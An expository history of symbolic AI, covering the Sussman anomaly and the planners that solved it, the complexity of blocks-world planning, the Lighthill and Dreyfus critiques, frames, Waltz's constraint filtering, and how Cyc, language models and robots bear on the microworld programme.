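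Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, argued that the trouble comes from how the goal is stated, not from the blocks world itself. If the goal also includes "C on the table", a program can build the tower from the bottom up, putting C on the table, B on C and A on B, without undoing anything. Korf contrasted this with Rubik's Cube, where every published method disturbs pieces already in place to position the others.

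Korf is right about the anomaly, but the extra subgoal and the bottom-up order are both knowledge about towers, and a programmer who supplies them has solved the difficult part. Researchers in the 1970s wanted a planner that could find the interleaved plan from the original two subgoals.

### How later planners handled it

In *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously* (1977, reprinted in a 1981 collection), Richard Waldinger of the research institute SRI proposed making a plan for one goal and then modifying it to achieve the second as well, instead of treating the first plan as fixed. In the anomaly, the plan for A on B is to move C to the table and then A onto B. Moving B onto C at the end would undo the first subgoal, so the planner looks for an earlier place to add that move. Both B and C are clear just after C reaches the table, so the planner inserts the move there, which gives the three-move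 plan. David Warren's planner WARPLAN, from 1974, also inserted new actions into the middle of an existing plan.

In *Interacting Goals in Problem Solving* (1974), Austin Tate, at Edinburgh, focused on how long each goal must remain true, which he called its "holding period." If the program achieves A on B first, that subgoal's holding period runs to the end of the plan and overlaps with the time when B must be clear. If it achieves B on C first, that subgoal's holding period overlaps with the clearing of A.

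A planner can solve this problem by clearing A at the start, putting B on C and then putting A on B. This requires dropping the restriction that A must be cleared immediately before it moves. Tate's 1975 conference paper identified that restriction in STRIPS, an earlier planner from SRI, which initially assumed that it could achieve an operator's preconditions right before it needed them. Tate's own planner, INTERPLAN, summarised the goal structure in a table he called a "ticklist", and his 1975 thesis describes how it used the table to detect and correct interactions.

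Earl Sacerdoti's planner NOAH, described in his *A Structure for Plans and Behavior*, left actions unordered until it had a reason to order them. It began with a one-step plan, "solve the given goal", and expanded it into more and more detailed actions. For the anomaly, the plan at first included putting A on B and putting B on C, in no set order. When NOAH filled in the details, it found that putting A on B would cover B, which had to be clear to be moved, so B had to move first. It also found that putting B on C would cover C, which had to move to free A, so C had to move before B. Only one order met both constraints, and it gave the shortest plan.

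NOAH also used critics, but to find conflicts within a plan before carrying it out, whereas HACKER created many of its critics from failures. A chart of the field's development in Hendler, Tate and Drummond's (1990) survey of planning shows both NOAH and INTERPLAN as descendants of HACKER.

Korf thought these methods had narrow limits. Most of them, though not Waldinger's, could only reorder the actions each subgoal needed separately, and could not add new actions to deal with an interaction. They also worked only where treating the subgoals as independent was a good first approximation. The anomaly meets that condition, because its three-move solution consists of the two moves for putting A on B and the one for putting B on C. Korf thought it highly unlikely that the same techniques could deal with Rubik's Cube.

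### How hard blocks world planning is

Finding *some* plan in the ordinary blocks world is easy. If the table has unlimited room and every block can hold one other block, a program can move all the blocks to the table and then build each tower from the bottom up. With n blocks, this takes at most 2n moves.

A slightly better version leaves a block alone if it and everything beneath it are already where the goal requires. Any plan must move every other block at least once, and this method moves each at most twice, so its plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one. General planners struggled with the Sussman anomaly for years, but these few lines of code written specially for blocks find the three-move solution by moving C to the table, B onto C and A onto B.

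Finding the *shortest* plan, however, is NP-hard, as Gupta and Nau proved in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (1992). They also found that the difficulty comes from what they called deadlocks, not from interactions like the one in the Sussman anomaly. They acknowledged that this was surprising, since the planning literature had used the blocks world mainly to illustrate those interactions.

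A deadlock can be as small as this. A is on C, B is on D, and the goal is to swap A and B. A can't go to D until B has left, and B can't go to C until A has left. One of them has to wait on the table, so the shortest plan takes three moves instead of two:

1. A to the table.
2. B onto C.
3. A onto D.

With one deadlock, it is simple to choose which block to move aside. In a large problem, many deadlocks can overlap, and moving one block to the table may resolve several of them. The hard part is choosing the blocks so that as few as possible need an extra move. Gupta and Nau showed that without deadlocks, a simple step-by-step strategy easily finds a shortest plan, even if the subgoals interfere as they do in the anomaly.

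### Language models and disguised blocks

Blocks world problems later became a common test for large language models, which had no planning procedure written into them. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University included these problems in PlanBench, a benchmark they introduced in 2022. The model reads a description of the possible actions, the starting arrangement and the goal, then writes a plan. A separate program checks whether the plan is legal and reaches the goal. The main test accepts any valid plan, so it poses the easy version of the problem rather than the NP-hard one.

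The benchmark also has a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words. "Pick up" becomes "attack", for example, and "put down" becomes "succumb". The rules have the same structure, so both versions are equally difficult for a conventional planner. A model that depends on familiar text about stacking blocks should do much worse on the disguised one.

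In one group's tests, GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems, most of which had four or five blocks, and almost none of the disguised ones. In September 2024 the same group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of larger, undisguised problems with 6 to 20 blocks.

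By November 2025 the gap between language models and conventional planners had largely closed on problems with ordinary names. Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested three models, including GPT-5, against LAMA, a strong conventional planner, on tasks from several planning domains. GPT-5 solved about as many of the ordinary tasks as LAMA. Disguising the names still made every model worse, but the loss was smaller than in earlier tests, and the models could now do a good deal of planning without familiar words.

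The same three researchers also tried something closer to HACKER in 2025. They asked a language model to write several Python functions that estimate how far a state is from the goal, rather than to solve each problem itself. They tested the functions on training problems, kept the best one and used it to guide an ordinary search. With the selected functions, the search solved many more new problems than it did with the best general-purpose estimates available to conventional planners. Unlike HACKER, which repaired a faulty procedure by working out why it had failed, this method discarded the functions that did worse.

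## Did the results carry over to real settings?

In June 1973 Minsky and Papert proposed a test outside the blocks world in *Proposal to Arpa for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*. They would tell a computer with a camera and a mechanical hand that a circuit board probably had a defective diode, third in the row on the left. The computer would have to find the diode, check it and replace it if necessary. It would have to do this without a diagram of the board, and handle curves, highlights and coloured stripes. A separate milestone was a machine that could make a cup of instant coffee. They wrote that they would be "surprised if any of them took as much as three years".

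The laboratory did not build the circuit-board machine in that time. By then, critics had begun to explain why programs that worked on blocks might not work elsewhere, and some people who had built or supervised those programs also expressed doubts.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving a growing number of grant applications in artificial intelligence, so it asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in the field, for an outsider's opinion. He finished his survey in July 1972, after two months of work. The Council published it with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

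Lighthill approved of research on practical automation and of computer models of the nervous system. He was much more critical of the work in between, which he called "building robots" and which included programs that stacked blocks. He blamed much of the field's disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possible combinations that Minsky and Papert had already criticized in theorem provers. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, explained that a search with n options at each of r steps has nʳ possible paths. Ten options over six steps give a million paths, and twenty options give 64 million.

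Lighthill discussed one piece of MIT work at length, Winograd's thesis on SHRDLU. He called it exceptionally good and credited it with changing how psychologists thought about language. But he pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been "just sufficient" for a slow conversation about a table top. The table top was also so limited that SHRDLU could settle ambiguous sentences by proving things about it. He wrote that any extension to a much wider subject would be "opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion".

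Like Minsky and Papert, Lighthill had concluded that general methods failed and that programs did well only when they contained a great deal of detailed human knowledge. Minsky and Papert took this as a reason to study knowledge, while Lighthill saw it as a setback because people had supplied the intelligence.

Sutherland replied that it didn't matter who supplied the knowledge, since the purpose of the research was to find out how to express and use it. He called Lighthill's pessimism about large knowledge bases "almost an act of faith", because nobody could yet know what better methods would achieve. John McCarthy, who led the work at Stanford, made a similar reply in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He pointed out that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He admitted that some researchers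 had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics.

McCarthy also complained of what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and reports that it did it, without identifying the mechanism that made it possible. Such a demonstration shows little about what the program could do with a different problem.

Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, sided with Lighthill. He doubted that researchers would find many general principles for using heuristics, although he named one theorem about guided search as an exception. He also said the laboratory's idea of heterarchy was not new, because he had come across the same idea in library automation in the 1950s.

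The replies established that a larger knowledge base need not lead to blind search, but neither side could settle the matter in 1973 because nobody had run SHRDLU on a much larger world. The report still did great damage to the field in Britain, where funding bodies lost confidence in AI research for almost a decade.

### Dreyfus on why microworlds do not add up

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT in the 1960s and later at Berkeley, thought the trouble would remain even with unlimited computing power. His dispute with the laboratory began several years before the work on microworlds. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) answered papers that Dreyfus had published in 1965 and 1967. Papert accused him of seeing one algorithm fail and concluding that no algorithm could succeed, and asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity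 might do better. Papert was responding to early claims about chess and other tasks, because Dreyfus had not yet made his argument about microworlds.

Dreyfus made that later argument in a new introduction to his book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1979, which he adapted as a chapter two years later (Dreyfus (1981), in *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation*). He restated it in 1988 with his brother Stuart, a professor of industrial engineering. The version that Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, gave can be set out in five steps:

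1. A physicist can study a simple system in isolation and later combine the model with others, because the same laws govern the parts and the whole.
2. The microworld researchers assumed that they could treat everyday domains in the same way.
3. An everyday domain such as business or the theatre makes sense only against a background of common human concerns. It is a local elaboration of one shared world and presupposes that world.
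4. The background consists largely of skills and practices, and people do not hold it as a set of facts and rules.
5. A microworld leaves the background out. Joining several of them therefore produces a larger collection of facts, but never the everyday world.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called a set of related facts a "universe" and an organised body of purposes, skills and practices a "world", so by their definition a microworld is not a world.

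SHRDLU illustrates the third step. A user could tell the program that he owned the blocks that weren't red, then ask whether he owned the box. It answered correctly by checking which objects it had marked as owned. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of symbolic artificial intelligence, observed that it did not understand what owning something is. It had no facts about people buying things, lending them or objecting when someone takes them. A programmer could add a microworld about buying, but that would need facts about money, promises and wanting things, which come up in nearly every other part of life too.

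The best reply is that Minsky and Papert had always planned to connect their microworlds, and nobody at MIT had proposed to stop at isolated domains. The engineer in their example used false models successfully because he knew where each one failed. In the 1973 proposal, the directors also addressed the worry that the list of parts might never end, guessing that intelligence had many subsystems but fewer than an Apollo mission. If the shared background is just a very large body of knowledge, builders can start anywhere and add the connections later.

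Dreyfus would answer that nobody had programmed the engineer's knowledge of which model to use. To choose a model, the engineer has to see what is relevant to his purpose. A program that uses another list of rules to judge relevance needs some way to decide which of those rules are relevant.

The argument therefore depends on the fourth step. The microworld plan could have worked, though slowly, if the background is a body of facts, but not if it is a skill that no set of facts can capture. The 1988 paper's evidence was the experience of the German philosopher Edmund Husserl, who spent twenty-five years trying to spell out what people take for granted about everyday objects and ended by calling it an "infinite task". His experience suggests that the task is very large, but it doesn't prove that the task is endless.

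Dreyfus (1992) admitted in *What Computers Still Can't Do* that he had at first been unable to justify his suspicion that facts and rules could not represent know-how. He credited his brother Stuart with the missing argument, that a chess beginner follows rules about material and control of the centre, while a grandmaster simply sees the right move. This describes how expertise feels but, as critics told the brothers, leaves open what the brain is doing. Dreyfus also accepted that nobody had proved rule-based intelligence impossible.

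### Frames and Winograd's doubts

Minsky had changed his approach by June 1974, when he issued *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* as a laboratory memo. He began by complaining that most theories in artificial intelligence and psychology used pieces of knowledge too small and unstructured to explain common sense. He proposed a larger unit called a frame, a data structure for a familiar situation such as a living room or a child's birthday party.

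The top of a frame holds what is always true of the situation it represents. The lower levels have slots, each with conditions on what may fill it and usually a default, which the program assumes until it learns otherwise. In Minsky's birthday frame, the present must please the host, and the default games include pin the tail on the donkey. If a frame fits badly, the program can use a record of how it differs from other frames to help choose which one to try next, an idea Minsky took from Winston's thesis.

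Frames revised the microworld idea more than they rejected it. Minsky listed his and Papert's microworlds among several recent attempts to organise knowledge in larger pieces. Their default values addressed a weakness by letting a program use an assumption without treating it as certain. But someone still had to write the frames, and Minsky conceded that "just constructing a knowledge base is a major intellectual research problem".

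One of the laboratory's children's stories suggests how hard that was. Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday. Penny tells her that Jack already has one and will make her take it back. Any child knows that "it" means the new kite. A program could work this out from a rule that people don't want a second of something they already have, but it is unclear which frame the rule belongs in. Dreyfus (1998), in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, added that the rule is false for marbles, cookies and dollar bills, and that these exceptions have exceptions, such as a child with too many marbles.

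Winograd's doubts grew over about ten years. In *Artificial Intelligence and Language Comprehension* (1976), he was still looking for the "atoms" and "particles" of knowledge, but he wrote that the programs of the late 1960s and early 1970s were much too literal. They built meaning from words as if from bricks and mortar, while ordinary speech only hints at meaning, so the programs were brittle outside a narrow and rather formal conversation. That description fits SHRDLU. In 1984 he wrote in *Scientific American* about how hard it was to formalise the background that determines which scripts and goals are relevant.

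In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Winograd and Fernando Flores gave an example that uses only ordinary words. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless to a thirsty person. A rule that water in vegetables doesn't count would cause a new mistake if the person were worried about damp.

Winograd's judgement deserves weight because he had good reason to want SHRDLU to grow. He was not entirely independent, though, since he had discussed these questions with Dreyfus and had begun teaching Heidegger, one of Dreyfus's main sources, to computer science students. His examples show that relevance depends on purpose, but they don't settle whether a machine could learn to judge relevance in some other way.

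### A method that did travel

David Waltz's thesis, finished at the laboratory in 1972, remained influential outside the blocks world for much longer. It dealt with the narrow problem of working out what each line in a drawing of flat-faced solids represents.

David Huffman and Max Clowes had separately begun this work in 1971. They gave each line one of four labels. A convex edge sticks out towards the viewer, like the near edge of a brick, and a concave edge is like the join between a wall and a floor. A boundary is an edge where an object hides whatever is behind it, and it has two labels because the object may be on either side of the line.

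Two lines meet at an L-shaped vertex, and each can take four labels, so there are 16 ways to label the vertex. Only six of these can occur if exactly three faces meet at every corner of a solid. Under the same condition, only three of the 64 ways to label an ARROW can occur, and five of the 64 for a FORK.

These restrictions can determine the label of every line in a drawing. If a brick floats in front of an empty background, its outline consists of boundaries. An ARROW with two boundary lines has only one possible labelling, in which its shaft is convex. The shaft runs to the FORK at the near corner. Only one of the FORK's five labellings contains a convex line, and all three of its lines are convex, so the remaining lines in the drawing must be convex too.

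Waltz added cracks between objects, shadows, and the lighting on each side of a line. His 11 kinds of line and nine combinations of lighting gave 99 labels, of which about 50 were physically possible. The number of conceivable labellings for a vertex rose enormously, but the number of possible ones rose much less:

| Vertex | Conceivable with 4 labels | Possible | Conceivable with about 50 labels | Possible |
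|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 16 | 6 | 2,500 | About 80 |
| ARROW | 64 | 3 | 125,000 | About 70 |

Waltz's program first gave each vertex its full list of possible labellings, then compared neighbouring vertices. A line must have the same label at both ends, so the program deleted any labelling that no labelling at the other end could match. Each deletion could rule out labellings at the next vertex, so the program continued until it could delete no more. Waltz had intended this filtering as preparation for a search, but it often left only one or very few labellings at each vertex.

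Waltz's program is good evidence against Lighthill's assumption about knowledge and search. When Waltz gave it more kinds of line to consider, it had less searching to do, because the extra knowledge ruled out far more combinations than it allowed. Shadows, which earlier vision programs had tried to avoid, helped show whether a block was resting on the table.

The filtering step does not depend on blocks. In 1977 Alan Mackworth described it in general terms. Each variable has a set of possible values, and constraints say which pairs of values can occur together. The program deletes a value if no value of a neighbouring variable is compatible with it. Sudoku players do the same when they cross out a number that already appears in the row. Richard Stallman and Sussman used a related method in the same year to analyse electronic circuits, and scheduling and timetabling programs still rely on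 constraint propagation.

Filtering alone cannot solve every problem. Suppose three countries all border one another and only red and blue are available. Each colour for one country is compatible with some colour for each neighbour, so the program deletes nothing, even though no solution exists. Programs therefore combine filtering with search. Line labelling was less successful in computer vision, because photographs of ordinary rooms rarely yield clean lines and most objects don't have flat faces. Filtering spread to other problems because their constraints can be stated exactly, whereas the kite and refrigerator problems are difficult because they lack such constraints.

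### What later systems show

Cyc came closest to a full trial of the original plan. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Its staff divided the knowledge into internally consistent "microtheories" and linked them in a hierarchy. In a 2025 history of the project, Yuxi Liu counted about 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million over four decades. Minsky and Papert had guessed that fewer than a million statements would be enough. Cyc found some commercial uses but did not develop anything like general common sense.

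Broad competence came from neural networks trained on very large amounts of data. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text across billions of pages, without being given a theory of birthdays or refrigerators. Current models easily handle Janet's kite and the thirsty person's question. Their designers did not build them by joining microworlds and did not need to write down the background knowledge first. Dreyfus was right about both points, and he had also identified neural networks as the alternative when many researchers still dismissed them.

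But he expected the networks to fail too. The 1988 paper suggested that a network might have to share human needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body, before it could generalise as people do. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) predicted that networks would run into a new version of the common-sense problem. They repeated a legend about an army network that seemed to recognise tanks hidden among trees but had actually learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. They also argued that networks trained on the same examples could give completely different answers on new ones, leaving no reason to trust any of them.

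The general prediction was wrong, although networks do still learn shortcuts like the one in the legend. Language models have no human body or upbringing, yet they usually generalise in ways that people find sensible. They also resemble one another more than the brothers expected. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared many models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Papert was right to ask about a machine a million times larger, but the larger machines succeeded with the kind of learning that he and Minsky had discouraged.

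The models acquired a great deal of common sense from a record of human life, without sharing that life. A defender of Dreyfus can reply that their background still came from us, because people with bodies, jobs and birthdays wrote the training text and it reflects what they cared about. That is probably true, but a defender who says so has given up the claim that a machine must share human life to acquire common sense.

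Schuering and Schmid defended Dreyfus on different grounds in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024). They argued that current systems only appear to have common sense, because they predict what they should do without really knowing what they are doing. This changes the question from what computers can do, which was the main subject of Dreyfus's predictions, to whether they understand. Papert had warned in 1968 that discussions of Dreyfus often shifted from one question to the other.

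The Dreyfuses gave business as an example of a domain that depends on a shared background, and it has provided a more direct test. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold some goods at a loss. Later that year, newer models with better tools ran the shop mostly at a profit, though they were still too easily talked into bad deals.

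Robots have come closer to passing Minsky and Papert's 1973 test. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a network that turns camera images and English instructions into movements. It could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Only 2.4% of the examples in its first stage of training came from mobile robots doing household tasks. The rest came from other robots, other tasks and the web. The network did worse at housework when the researchers left out the data from other robots.
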